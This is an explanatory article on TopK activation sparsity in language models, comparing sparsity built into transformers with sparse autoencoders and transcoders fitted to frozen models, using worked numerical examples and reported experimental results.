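# TopK sparsity built into transformers compared with sparse autoencoders fitted to trained models

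## What are the two ways to get sparse units, and why want them?

A language model computes with vectors of activations, long lists of numbers that change with every word it processes. Most of these numbers are non-zero at any moment, and few have a meaning that a person could put into words. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that explains a network's behaviour by its internal computations, have therefore looked for units that each stand for one recognisable thing and are sparse, meaning that only a handful are active on any input. They can either train a model to compute with sparse units from the start, or fit a second network that rewrites a trained model's activations in sparse form.

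### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries one vector per token, called the residual stream, through a stack of layers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes this vector as a sum. Leaving normalisation steps aside, the vector after any layer equals the token's starting vector plus everything that the components so far have added to it. These components are attention, which moves information between token positions, and the multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately.

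An MLP layer multiplies the residual vector h by a matrix W₁, which usually gives a much longer vector. It then applies a nonlinear function to every entry, such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. A second matrix W₂ brings the result back to the original length. With ReLU, the layer adds W₂ · ReLU(W₁h + b₁) + b₂ to the residual stream, where b₁ and b₂ are learned constants.

The entries of the long middle vector are the neurons. Each neuron has a row of W₁, which determines what inputs make it active, and a column of W₂, which is the vector it adds to the residual stream when it is active. The output of an MLP layer is a sum with one term per active neuron, plus the constant. A person might be able to read that sum if it had eight terms, but not if it had thousands.

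One reason to look at neurons rather than the coordinates of the residual stream is that none of those coordinates is special. As Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) point out in *Toy Models of Superposition*, one could rotate a residual stream vector, undo the rotation in the weights that come next, and have exactly the same model. ReLU breaks this symmetry because it acts on each neuron separately. This gives a model some reason to line up its concepts with single neurons, but doesn't guarantee that it will.

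### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. In an older image classifier, one neuron responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Such neurons are called polysemantic, while a neuron that responds to only one thing is called monosemantic. Polysemantic neurons are awkward to work with because you can't tell from a neuron's activation which of its meanings is present, and intervening on it can affect behaviour connected with all of them.

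In at least one model, neurons are polysemantic mostly in their weaker activations. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, tested neurons of Gemma 3 4B, an open model from Google, against the units of transcoders, sparse networks that learn to predict an MLP layer's output from its input. The neurons were about as interpretable as the transcoder units on the texts that activated each unit most strongly, but noticeably less interpretable on texts sampled from the whole range of activation.

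The leading explanation is the superposition hypothesis, that models represent more features than they have dimensions. A feature is any property of the input that a model represents, such as past tense or the name of a character, and is assumed to correspond to a direction in the space of activations. A space with 500 dimensions has room for only 500 directions at right angles to each other, but it has room for many more that are nearly at right angles. When features share the space this way, they interfere, so one active feature looks like slight activity in others. This interference does little harm if features are rare, because they are then seldom active at the same time.

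Two features can share a direction in the way that two signals can share one pointer in a shop. A customer at the front door pushes the pointer to the right, and a delivery at the back door pushes it to the left. One pointer is enough as long as the two rarely arrive together, because when they do, the pushes cancel and the shopkeeper learns of neither.

Elhage and colleagues found this arrangement, which they call an antipodal pair, in small networks trained on artificial data. The networks had to compress a list of features into a narrower layer and then reconstruct it. When the features were nearly always present, a network with five features and a two-dimensional layer stored only the two most important. As the features became rarer, the networks began to store more features than the layer had dimensions. In a larger version, the extra features first formed antipodal pairs and then more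 elaborate geometric patterns. A purely linear network never stored more features than dimensions, because doing so required a ReLU at the output to filter out small amounts of interference.

That settles the question only for toy networks. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) comes closer to real language, using a small model trained on children's stories. One of its MLP layers has 8,192 neurons, of which at most eight are active at a time, and most can be interpreted individually. Korznikov and colleagues trained an ordinary layer with 1,024 neurons to imitate it. By a measure of which neurons are active together, about 150 neurons in the wide layer accounted for 80% of what each neuron in the narrow layer responded to. One narrow-layer neuron responded to body parts, verbs after "they" and expressions of time, among other things. Compressing a layer of largely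 interpretable neurons is therefore enough to produce polysemantic ones. The experiment doesn't show whether ordinary training produces them in the same way, because the narrow layer was trained only to copy the wide one, not to predict text.

If the superposition hypothesis is right, a dense model (one trained without a constraint on how many activations are non-zero) is a compressed version of a wider, sparser one. The wider version would be useful in practice. Elhage and colleagues argue that a complete list of a model's features would greatly help anyone who hopes to show that the model will never do some harmful thing. If the model had no superposition and its features lined up with neurons, that list would be the list of neurons.

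### Keeping only the k largest values

The simplest way to make a vector sparse is the TopK activation, which keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. In *TopK Language Models*, Takahashi, Inaba and colleagues (2025) define it using a threshold τ, the k-th largest entry. The function sets every entry below τ to zero and leaves the others unchanged.

Take the vector (0.9, −0.2, 1.4, 0.3, 0.1, 0.7) and let k = 2. The two largest entries are 1.4 and 0.9, so τ is 0.9 and the result is

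(0.9, 0, 1.4, 0, 0, 0).

The entries that TopK keeps retain their values and positions. TopK sets the entry 0.7 to zero here, but would have kept it if enough of the other entries had been smaller. This differs from ReLU, where whether an entry is kept depends only on its own value.

L0 is the number of non-zero values in a vector. Here it falls from six to two. Normally k sets L0 directly, but designers often apply ReLU as well, which makes L0 smaller than k when fewer than k entries are positive. The older way to get sparsity is to add a penalty on the sum of the absolute values (the L1 penalty) to the training objective. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) explains that this penalty only approximates L0, needs tuning to reach a given sparsity, and pushes all positive activations towards zero, including those that should be large.

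TopK also changes how a network learns. Training uses gradients, which measure how much the error would change if a number in the network changed slightly, and adjusts the weights accordingly. Slightly changing the entry 0.3 in the example doesn't affect the output, because the entry stays below the threshold and its output stays zero, so its gradient is zero. If the gradient that arrives at the output of TopK is (g₁, g₂, g₃, g₄, g₅, g₆), only the kept entries receive gradient, and (g₁, 0, g₃, 0, 0, 0) passes back. A unit that never makes it into the top k therefore gets no gradient to improve it, and may stay inactive for good. Makhzani and Frey (2013) state this gradient rule in *k-Sparse Autoencoders*, and also note that choosing the k entries is the only nonlinear step in their network.

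### Loss and perplexity

Any constraint on a model may make its predictions worse, so a comparison needs to measure how well each model predicts. The standard measure is cross-entropy loss. At each position in a text, the model gives a probability p to the token that actually comes next, and the loss is the average of −ln p over all positions. It is measured in nats because the logarithm is natural. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one quarter has a loss of ln 4, or about 1.39 nats.

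Perplexity is the exponential of the loss. For that model it is 4, the same uncertainty as a choice among four equally likely tokens. More realistically, a 24-layer dense model that Takahashi and colleagues trained for comparison has a perplexity of 11.76 on held-out web text, which is a loss of 2.46 nats. Equal increases in loss multiply perplexity by equal factors, so an extra 0.1 nats always raises perplexity by about 10.5%.

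Loss and perplexity are not very useful for comparing results on different texts. The story model of Korznikov and colleagues has a loss of only 1.466 nats, a perplexity of about 4.3, because stories for small children are easy to predict.

### Two strategies, from 2013 to 2026

Built-in sparsity is activation sparsity that researchers impose while training the transformer, so that the model itself computes with sparse units. A post-hoc sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that learns to rewrite a trained model's activations as a sum of a few learned directions, while the model's weights stay fixed. The SAE's latents are the coordinates of its sparse code and are distinct from the model's own neurons.

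Both approaches took TopK from work unrelated to language. An autoencoder is a network trained to reproduce its own input by way of an intermediate code. In 2013, Makhzani and Frey built one that kept only the k largest entries of the code. They wanted to improve classification, and tested it on handwritten digits and photographs of toys. Its codes led to better classification than those of several established methods, including autoencoders trained to remove noise from their input.

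Elhage and colleagues wrote in 2022 that interpretability researchers could create models without superposition, find an overcomplete basis (more directions than there are dimensions) in an ordinary model after training, or combine the two. In their toy networks, an L1 penalty on the activations easily removed superposition but raised the loss. They expected a large drop in performance for real models with a fixed number of neurons, because superposition lets a network act like a larger one. They were less sure about models with a fixed amount of computation, where skipping inactive neurons efficiently could free enough computation for a much wider layer. Searching for directions after training leaves the model's performance unchanged.

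Early results on the built-in approach were encouraging but came only from small networks. In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) trained networks to recover 512 features from 64 numbers. A network with 1,024 neurons, trained at a high learning rate, had at least one monosemantic neuron for 508 of the features, and its loss was no worse than that of far more polysemantic networks. Adding neurons produced more monosemantic ones but required more computation. When Jermyn and colleagues tried to reduce the computation with a simple form of sparsity, the loss rose substantially.

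Researchers turned to autoencoders in 2023. Bricken and colleagues had tried to train sparse models but gave up, arguing that the usual training loss can favour polysemantic neurons even when only one neuron may be active at a time. They instead fitted autoencoders with between 512 and 131,072 latents to 8 billion activation vectors from the 512 MLP neurons of a one-layer transformer. They found latents that were much easier to interpret than the neurons. Within a year, the same approach had yielded millions of features from Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet, and *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* had added the 2013 TopK function to the method.

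Built-in sparsity never quite disappeared. *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (Mack, Tou and colleagues, 2026) mentions a 2023 model with a TopK "codebook" at each layer. The approach returned in strength in 2025 with the TopK LM of Takahashi and colleagues, which applies TopK to the outputs of most of its layers. Dissatisfaction with autoencoders drove this return, because two autoencoders fitted to the same model from different random starting points can learn different features, which makes it hard to follow a concept through a model's training. In July 2026, Mack and colleagues reported models of about 200 million and 1.3 billion parameters with a sparse bottleneck in front of every MLP layer. The Sparse Transformer (ST) of Korznikov and colleagues, with TopK inside very wide MLP layers, followed in October. It is far smaller and is also meant to provide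 a model with known sparse units for testing autoencoders.

### What else goes by the name of sparsity

Activation sparsity, the subject so far, means that few units are non-zero on a given input, though all the weights connecting them may be used across different inputs. Weight sparsity means that most of the weights are permanently zero. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes models of this kind, the sparsest of which keep about one weight in a thousand and, less strictly, one activation in four. Sparse attention limits which token positions exchange information, as in the 2019 model called Sparse Transformer. Mixture-of-experts routing sends each token to a few of many large blocks of neurons, mainly to save computation, and the neurons inside a chosen block can still be as dense and polysemantic as before.

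### Changing a model and describing one

A TopK layer in a transformer and a TopK autoencoder can both have a wide vector, a step that keeps k entries, and a matrix with one learned direction per unit. They differ in whether the model depends on the sparse vector. In a transformer with built-in sparsity, the layer that uses the sparse vector has no other source, so it stops working if the vector is removed. In the models of Mack and colleagues, for example, nothing reaches an MLP layer except through the sparse code. Removing an autoencoder doesn't change how the frozen model runs.

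A missing latent is therefore ambiguous, as Takahashi and colleagues stress. If no latent stands for the Golden Gate Bridge, the autoencoder may have missed the concept, or the model may never have represented it distinctly, and the autoencoder alone can't settle which. With built-in sparse units, there is no second network that could have missed the concept. But while an autoencoder only describes an existing model, TopK requires training a new one, which may predict less well and whose neurons may differ from anything inside the models people already use. Sparsity alone also doesn't make those neurons meaningful, so whether they are still has to be tested.

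## How is a TopK autoencoder fitted to a frozen model?

To fit a TopK autoencoder, researchers run the frozen model on a large amount of text and record its activation vectors at one layer. They then train the autoencoder to rebuild each vector from only k of its learned directions. OpenAI's *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* introduced the modern version of this procedure and used it to train an autoencoder with 16 million latents on GPT-4's activations.

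### Recording the activations

The OpenAI team took residual stream vectors from five sixths of the way through GPT-4, and from layer 8 of 12 in GPT-2 small, an open model from 2019. They expected layers near the end to contain many features, but wanted to avoid layers that specialise in predicting the next token. In GPT-2 small, simple token patterns explained latents from earlier layers better, while latents from later layers matched known concepts more closely.

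The model processes the text as usual, and the researchers save one vector per token as training data for the autoencoder. The GPT-4 autoencoder was trained on 40 billion tokens. Public TopK autoencoders for two of the small Pythia models used 8.2 billion, according to *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026), and several of the experiments below used a billion or fewer. Each training batch should mix many texts. For example, *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) took up to 512 random tokens from each text and drew its batches from a shuffled pool of 163,840.

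The OpenAI team also centred each vector and scaled it to length 1. Without the scaling, a few very long vectors would dominate the error. In most layers of GPT-2 small, the vector for the first token of a text is more than ten times as long as the others.

### Encoding, selecting and decoding

The autoencoder itself has two equations:

z = TopK(W_enc(x − b_pre))

x̂ = W_dec z + b_pre

Here x is a recorded vector of d numbers, and z is its code, with n latents, where n is usually much larger than d. Each row of the encoder matrix W_enc determines what makes one latent active, and the matching column of the decoder matrix W_dec is the direction that latent adds to the reconstruction x̂. The encoder subtracts a learned vector b_pre, which starts near the centre of the data, and the decoder adds it back.

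Take a very small autoencoder with d = 3, n = 6 and k = 2. Let x = (0.7, 1.7, 1.0) and b_pre = (0.1, 0.2, −0.3), so that x − b_pre = (0.6, 1.5, 1.3). If the first row of W_enc is (1, 0.2, 0), the first latent gets 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9. If the third row is (0, 0.5, 0.5), the third latent gets 0.75 + 0.65 = 1.4. Suppose the other four rows give −0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.7. These are the six values from the earlier TopK example, and the code is again

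z = (0.9, 0, 1.4, 0, 0, 0).

The decoder now needs only two of its six columns. Let them be (0.6, 0.8, 0) for the first latent and (0, 0.6, 0.8) for the third, both of length 1. Then

x̂ = 0.9 · (0.6, 0.8, 0) + 1.4 · (0, 0.6, 0.8) + (0.1, 0.2, −0.3) = (0.64, 1.76, 0.82).

The difference x − x̂ is (0.06, −0.06, 0.18), and its squared length is 0.0396. Training adjusts W_enc, W_dec and b_pre to minimize the average of this squared error. The full recipe also includes a small extra loss to revive latents that have stopped activating.

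Researchers usually report the fraction of variance unexplained, which is the average squared error divided by the average squared error from always guessing the mean activation. If b_pre equaled the mean in this example, guessing it would give a squared error of 0.6² + 1.5² + 1.3² = 4.30, so the reconstruction leaves about 0.9% unexplained, much less than real autoencoders usually leave.

### Why TopK replaced the L1 penalty

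Earlier autoencoders, including those of Bricken and colleagues, used ReLU and minimised ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁, where ‖z‖₁ is the L1 penalty. Researchers have to tune λ to get the L0 they want, whereas with TopK they set k.

The penalty also makes active latents too small. Suppose only one latent is active, with value z and a direction of length 1, and reconstruction is best at z = a. The loss is then (a − z)² + λz, which is lowest at z = a − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, a latent that should be 1.4 settles at 1.3, and one that should be 0.9 settles at 0.8.

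*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* describes a test for this shrinkage in trained autoencoders. The OpenAI team kept each autoencoder's choice of active latents and searched for the values that gave the best reconstruction. These values were higher on average than the encoder's own for ReLU autoencoders with an L1 penalty, as the argument above predicts, but not for TopK autoencoders. With the same L0, TopK gave lower error than ReLU, and the gap grew as the team added latents. Correcting the values closed only part of this gap, so shrinkage can't be the only reason TopK does better.

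A TopK autoencoder adapts closely to the k used in training, so raising k well above that value afterwards makes the reconstruction worse. Balagansky, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets to Preserve Interpretability*, avoided this by averaging the error over every k from 1 to 128 during training. On Google's open model Gemma 2 2B, their single autoencoder matched or beat separate ones trained for k = 32, 64 and 128.

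The main alternative to TopK is JumpReLU, which keeps a latent's value only if it exceeds a threshold learned for that latent. This lets the number of active latents vary from token to token, but reaching a chosen average number requires tuning a penalty. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), Google's collection of autoencoders for its Gemma 3 models, uses JumpReLU throughout.

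### How error changes with n and k

The OpenAI team trained many autoencoders on GPT-4 and fitted a formula to their normalised error, the squared error divided by the error from guessing the mean:

L(n, k) = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k · ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

Only the first term depends on the number of latents n. The second is a floor, the error that would remain with an unlimited dictionary. Putting in some values gives approximately:

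| Number of latents | Error at k = 32 | Error at k = 128 |
|---|---|---|
| 131,072 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| 1,048,576 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| Unlimited | 0.20 | 0.18 |

Using eight times as many latents therefore brings a somewhat similar gain to using four times as many active ones. Extra latents also help more when k is larger, with each doubling of n reducing the first term by about 11% at k = 32 and by about 14% at k = 128. The formula holds only while k is small compared with d, because reconstruction becomes trivial as k approaches d. It also describes autoencoders trained until their error stops improving, and the team didn't have enough compute to train the 16-million-latent autoencoder that long.

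Larger language models need larger dictionaries. Within the GPT-4 family, at k = 32, bigger models required more latents to reach the same error.

Low reconstruction error isn't enough to make an autoencoder useful, though. With k = 1 and unlimited latents, an autoencoder could reconstruct every possible activation perfectly by giving each its own latent, but those latents wouldn't show how the activations are built up. The team also found that many activations of the learned latents, especially in GPT-4, did not yet fit a single meaning.

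### Letting the number of active latents vary

Ordinary TopK gives every token the same number of active latents, though some tokens probably need more than others. BatchTopK instead applies the limit to a whole training batch, keeping the B × k largest values across all B tokens (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024, *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*).

Suppose a batch contains the token from the example above and a second token with latent values (0.2, 0.4, 0.1, 0, 0.6, 0.1). With k = 2, TopK keeps 1.4 and 0.9 for the first token and 0.6 and 0.4 for the second. BatchTopK keeps the four largest values in the batch (1.4, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6), so the first token gets three latents and the second gets one.

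During training, BatchTopK selects the largest latent values across a whole batch, so a token's code depends on which other tokens are in the batch. To avoid this dependence after training, BatchTopK uses a fixed threshold, calculated by taking the smallest selected value in each of a series of batches and averaging them. On GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK reconstructed activations better than TopK with the same average number of active latents per token. The number for individual tokens ranged from one to more than 80. Many of the lowest counts came from the marker that opens each text, which carries little information.

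### Nested dictionaries

Larger dictionaries can also cause general latents to miss cases they should cover. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a model trained on children's stories. In an autoencoder with 300 latents, one latent was active on female words, including "she", "girl" and the name "Lily". In a version with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent was no longer active on "Lily", because a separate Lily latent was active instead. This is called feature absorption, and it happens because the direction of the Lily latent can include the direction for female words, so the autoencoder needs only one active latent instead of two. Someone who looked only at the general latent would wrongly conclude that the model doesn't represent Lily as a female name.

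Matryoshka autoencoders, named after Russian nesting dolls, discourage absorption by making the first part of the dictionary work on its own. If x̂_m is the reconstruction from only the first m latents, the training loss is

Σ ‖x − x̂_m‖², summed over several values of m.

For Gemma 2 2B, Bussmann, Nabeshima and their colleagues used m = 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536. If a general latent among the first 2,048 didn't fire on "Lily" because a later latent covered it, the error of the smallest reconstruction, which uses only those first 2,048 latents, would increase. Earlier latents therefore tend to represent general concepts, and later ones specific concepts.

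They measured absorption using latents for the first letter of a word. With an average of 40 active latents, the nested autoencoder had an absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for an ordinary BatchTopK autoencoder. It explained slightly less of the variance (70% rather than 72%) and took about 50% longer to train. These drawbacks seem small if the aim is to interpret the latents. Google used a version of the nested loss for Gemma Scope 2, according to *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*.

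### Transcoders

An autoencoder reconstructs a vector at one point in the model, but doesn't show how the model computed it. A transcoder has the same kind of encoder and decoder, but its target is an MLP layer's output, which it predicts from the layer's input:

loss = ‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖², plus a sparsity penalty if the activation function needs one,

where TC(x) is the transcoder's output. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, used ReLU and an L1 penalty, but TopK works here as well.

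The change of target makes it easier to trace how latents in different layers affect each other. If an autoencoder latent comes before an MLP layer and another comes after it, the effect of one on the other passes through many dense neurons and changes with the input. When transcoders stand in for the MLP layers, the direct contribution of an earlier latent to a later one at the same token is

(activation of the earlier latent) × (its decoder direction · the later latent's encoder direction).

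The dot product depends only on the weights. If it is 0.5 and the earlier latent has the value 1.4, the contribution is 0.7. Dunefsky and colleagues interpreted some latents without running the model on any text. For one latent in the first layer of GPT-2 small, they multiplied its encoder direction by the starting vector of every token. The highest-scoring tokens were endings such as "owsky", "chenko" and "kowski", which suggests that the latent stands for Eastern European, mainly Polish, surnames.

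### Sharing the budget across layers

A cross-layer transcoder covers the whole model. Each latent takes its input from one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Some layers are much harder to reconstruct than others, so Zhuo and colleagues selected the active latents from all layers together instead of allowing k in each layer. Their method, Cross-Layer TopK, multiplies each latent's value by the norm of its decoder weights and keeps the largest results across all layers.

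The test used Qwen3-8B-Base, an open model with 36 layers, with 32,768 latents per layer and 3.2 billion training tokens. The two fixed-budget methods in the table both allow 360 active latents per token, or 10 per layer when the budget is split evenly. The replacement score is the share of the influence on the model's next-token prediction that passes only through latents, not through reconstruction errors, averaged over 100 prompts.

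| Method | Active latents per token | Variance unexplained | Replacement score |
|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 452 | 32.17% | 0.589 |
| BatchTopK across layers | 289 | 29.04% | 0.578 |
| TopK in each layer | 360 | 27.64% | 0.577 |
| Cross-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.07% | 0.617 |

Cross-Layer TopK, which shares the budget across layers, lowered the unexplained variance by only 0.57 percentage points compared with TopK with a fixed budget per layer. In layers 15 to 19, the hardest to reconstruct, the reduction was 1.3 to 1.6 points. Layer 16 received an average of 14.36 active latents and layer 36 only 0.90. Cross-Layer TopK reconstructed the first 27 layers better than the fixed budget did and the last nine worse.

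During training, BatchTopK selected latents across the batch, and its unexplained variance was 26.98%, slightly lower than that of Cross-Layer TopK. The thresholds that later replaced this selection were too high, especially for rare latents, so too few latents became active. JumpReLU had the worst reconstruction even though it had 452 active latents, well above its target of 360. Because it missed that target, the comparison partly reflects how hard JumpReLU is to tune.

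Fixing the number of active latents also speeds up training, because the decoder can skip the inactive ones. On 128 GPUs, this cut the time per training step from 1.025 to 0.355 seconds, a 2.9x speedup. TopK with a fixed budget in each layer could use the same shortcut, so most of the speedup comes from fixing the number of active latents rather than sharing it across layers.

### The part that no latent accounts for

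Every activation is the sum of its reconstruction and an error. In the small example, the error was (0.06, −0.06, 0.18). Someone who reads only the active latents will miss any information in the error.

The usual score, the share of variance explained, can make this error look much smaller than it is. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) studied models in which a few extremely large activation values make most of the variance lie along one direction. Their TopK autoencoders for the open model Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside that direction unexplained. If an autoencoder reconstructs the dominant direction almost perfectly, the unexplained fraction of the remaining variance is about 1/(1 − w) times the overall unexplained fraction, where w is the share of variance along the dominant direction.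 This factor is about 890 for Qwen-2.5-7B. Removing the dominant direction before training and adding it back afterwards reduced the error in the rest by 33.9% for this model, but by less than 5% for the other models they tested.

Dropping the L1 penalty also had a disadvantage in these experiments. TopK doesn't penalize large latent values, so many different sets of latents can reconstruct the dominant direction equally well, and two training runs usually end up with different sets. In GPT-2, only 6.4% of the 50 latents with the most effect on the model's predictions reappeared in another run. Adding an L1 penalty to TopK raised this to 94.9%, while L0 and the error changed by less than 1%.

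It is less clear what the error contains. The floor in OpenAI's formula suggests that some of it would remain however many latents the autoencoder had. The OpenAI team tentatively suggested that this may be because activations include parts with little structure, perhaps even pure noise. When they trained autoencoders on random noise with as many dimensions as GPT-2 small's activations, the error fell only as n^−0.04, compared with about n^−0.26 for real activations.

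*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) predicted about half of the reconstruction error by multiplying the original activation by a fixed matrix, though the figure ranged from 15% to 72% between autoencoders. Larger autoencoders also mostly failed on the same tokens as smaller ones. The predictable part of the error probably includes features that a larger dictionary would learn. The rest stayed about the same size in the middle layers as dictionaries grew with L0 held fixed, and new autoencoders trained on it learned less interpretable latents. It also affects the model's predictions in proportion to its size. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* left the cause of the error floor open, and *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, still allows for both imperfect training and structure that a sparse dictionary for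 a single layer can't represent well.

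## How is TopK built into a transformer?

A transformer with built-in TopK has no reconstruction error, because it computes with the sparse vector directly. The designer must choose where in each layer to put the TopK step, or gate. It can act on the neurons inside an MLP layer, on the vector that a component adds to the residual stream, on the residual stream itself, or at many points at once. This choice determines which parts of the model become sparse and how many units it can have.

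### Inside the MLP layer

Korznikov and colleagues put the gate in the middle of the MLP layer, right after ReLU. Each MLP layer of their Sparse Transformer (ST) computes

MLP(x) = V_out · TopK(ReLU(V_in x)),

where V_in and V_out correspond to W₁ and W₂ in an ordinary MLP layer. The only differences are the extra step and the missing constants. The main model has five layers and a residual stream of only 256 numbers, but each MLP layer has 8,192 neurons, or 32 for every number in the stream. A ratio of about 4 is more usual. TopK keeps eight of these neurons.

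Suppose a layer had six neurons and k = 2, and ReLU gave (0.9, 0, 1.4, 0.3, 0.1, 0.7). The output would be 0.9v₁ + 1.4v₃, where v₁ and v₃ are the first and third columns of V_out. In the real model, the output is a weighted sum of at most eight such columns. Across all five layers, at most 40 of the 40,960 neurons are active at each token.

Everything outside the MLP layers stays dense. Attention works as usual, and the residual stream receives the sum of the eight columns, which generally has no zeros. The 8,192 columns share 256 dimensions, so superposition remains in the residual stream even if every neuron has a single meaning.

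Adding neurons to this design is fairly simple, because doubling their number doubles the number of weights in the MLP layers and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. Korznikov and colleagues trained 35 versions, combining seven widths with k = 8, 16, 32, 64 or no gate. They chose the one with 8,192 neurons and k = 8 because it was the sparsest version in which few neurons had stopped firing.

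### On what a component adds

The 2023 model with a "codebook" at each layer, a forerunner of the TopK transformers, has its gate slightly later. Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023), in *Codebook Features*, replaced an activation vector a with a sum of k vectors from a learned list:

a → Σ cᵢ, over the k codes cᵢ most similar to a.

Similarity here is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, so their lengths don't affect it. For example, if a = (3, 1), k = 1 and the codes are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0), the cosines are 0.95, 0.32 and −0.95, so the output is (1, 0). The vector (6, 2) gives the same output. A code is either on or off, whereas a neuron that passes a TopK gate keeps its value.

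For an MLP layer, the codebook acts on the layer's output just before the model adds it to the residual stream. Each attention head has its own codebook, which also acts before the head's output reaches the stream. The stream still carries everything that earlier layers added to it, which Tamkin and colleagues considered important for training deep networks.

Tamkin and colleagues started from trained dense models and fine-tuned them with the codebooks in place. They trained on the usual prediction loss plus the squared distance between each activation vector and the sum of its chosen codes. Without the second term, the codes could keep growing, because cosine similarity ignores their length. They also tried freezing the language model and training only the codebooks, as one would fit an autoencoder. This made predictions significantly worse, so the model needed to adapt to its codebooks.

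On Wikipedia text, a fine-tuned 24-layer model with 410 million parameters had a loss of 2.41 nats. Adding codebooks with k = 8 to its attention heads raised the loss to 2.74, about the same as that of a dense model with 160 million parameters. MLP layers were harder to compress. Codebooks with k = 100 on these layers gave a loss of 3.03, and lowering it to 2.57 took sixteen grouped codebooks with k = 64 each, or 1,024 active codes in total.

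Tamkin and colleagues also trained small networks on number sequences from an artificial machine with 100 states. The MLP layers had only 128 neurons, but individual codes came to represent individual states. When such a code was active, the machine was in the corresponding state 97.1% of the time on average, compared with 70.5% for the best matching neuron. Replacing the active MLP codes with those of another state shifted the network's predictions almost entirely to that state. However, these results come from a network with k = 1, which followed the machine's rules only 64% of the time, compared with 96% for a network with k = 128 and 97% for one without codebooks.

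### On the output of a whole layer

On their project page, Takahashi and colleagues present the TopK LM as a way to build the autoencoder into the language model from the start. They applied TopK, with k = 64, to the output of every layer except the last two in a standard Llama architecture. The models have 8, 16 or 24 layers, and the hidden state, which is the residual stream vector between layers, has 1,024 or 2,048 dimensions.

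It matters a great deal whether this gate comes before or after the model adds a layer's update to the residual stream. Let the vector entering a layer be h = (0, 0, 0, 0.8, 0, 0.5), let the layer's update be u = (0.9, −0.2, 1.4, −0.5, 0.1, 0.2), and let k = 2. Then

- with the gate after the addition, TopK(h + u) = TopK(0.9, −0.2, 1.4, 0.3, 0.1, 0.7) = (0.9, 0, 1.4, 0, 0, 0);
- with the gate before the addition, h + TopK(u) = (0.9, 0, 1.4, 0.8, 0, 0.5).

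Applying a TopK gate before a layer's output is added to the residual stream makes each update sparse, but the sum of the updates can still be dense. In a 24-layer model with 22 gated layers, each layer can change up to 64 of the stream's 1,024 dimensions. Together they could make up to 22 × 64 = 1,408 changes, enough to make the stream completely dense.

Takahashi and colleagues give no equation for the addition, but their descriptions fit a TopK gate after it much better than one before it. They state that TopK makes the model's hidden states equivalent to autoencoder latents, which could not be true if those states were dense. They also widened the hidden state, but not the MLP layers, to make up for the sparsity. In a Japanese version from March 2026, they describe TopK as acting on each layer's output activations, and use hidden states of 2,048 and 3,072 dimensions, against 1,024 in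 the dense model. However, the original paper describes TopK as replacing a layer's "final activation function", which in a standard transformer is inside the MLP layer and so comes before the addition. This is probably loose wording, since they number neurons by their position in the hidden state.

If the gate does come after the addition, at most 64 nonzero numbers per token leave a gated layer. The vector is dense only within the layer, before it reaches the gate. The residual stream is then no longer a running total of everything the components have added. In the example, the gate removes the 0.8 and 0.5 that earlier layers had written. Information gets through a layer only if its value stays among the 64 largest or the layer copies it to another unit whose value does.

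TopK also makes the choice of coordinates in the residual stream matter. In a dense model, rotating the stream doesn't change the output if the next weights undo the rotation. With TopK, the rotation would change which entries are largest, and therefore which ones the gate removes. This favors aligning concepts with single coordinates, and it is why Takahashi and colleagues can treat each coordinate as a neuron and follow it from layer to layer.

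### At every step of the computation

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI put gates almost everywhere in their weight-sparse transformers. Each gate applies a function called AbsTopK, which keeps the k values that are largest in magnitude. The sparsity at each gate is mild, since k is usually a quarter of the vector's length. For (0.9, −1.1, 1.4, 0.3, 0.1, 0.7) and k = 2, TopK keeps 0.9 and 1.4, while AbsTopK keeps −1.1 and 1.4.

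Negative values matter here because most of the gated vectors have not passed through ReLU. Even MLP neurons can use both signs, since these models replace ReLU with a smoother function that lets small negative values through. In a model trained on Python code, one neuron is positive when a string opens with a double quotation mark and negative when it opens with a single one. A later attention head uses this value to close the string correctly. Ordinary TopK would tend to remove the neuron's negative values.

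One gate acts on the vector that each attention or MLP layer reads from the residual stream, and another acts on the vector it writes back. Inside the layers, AbsTopK acts on the MLP neurons and separately on the queries, keys and values, the vectors that determine what attention moves between positions. The stream usually has 2,048 dimensions, of which each layer reads at most 512 and writes to at most 512. Gao and colleagues point out that this does not make the stream itself sparse, because different layers can write to different dimensions and the stream's entries are rarely exactly zero.

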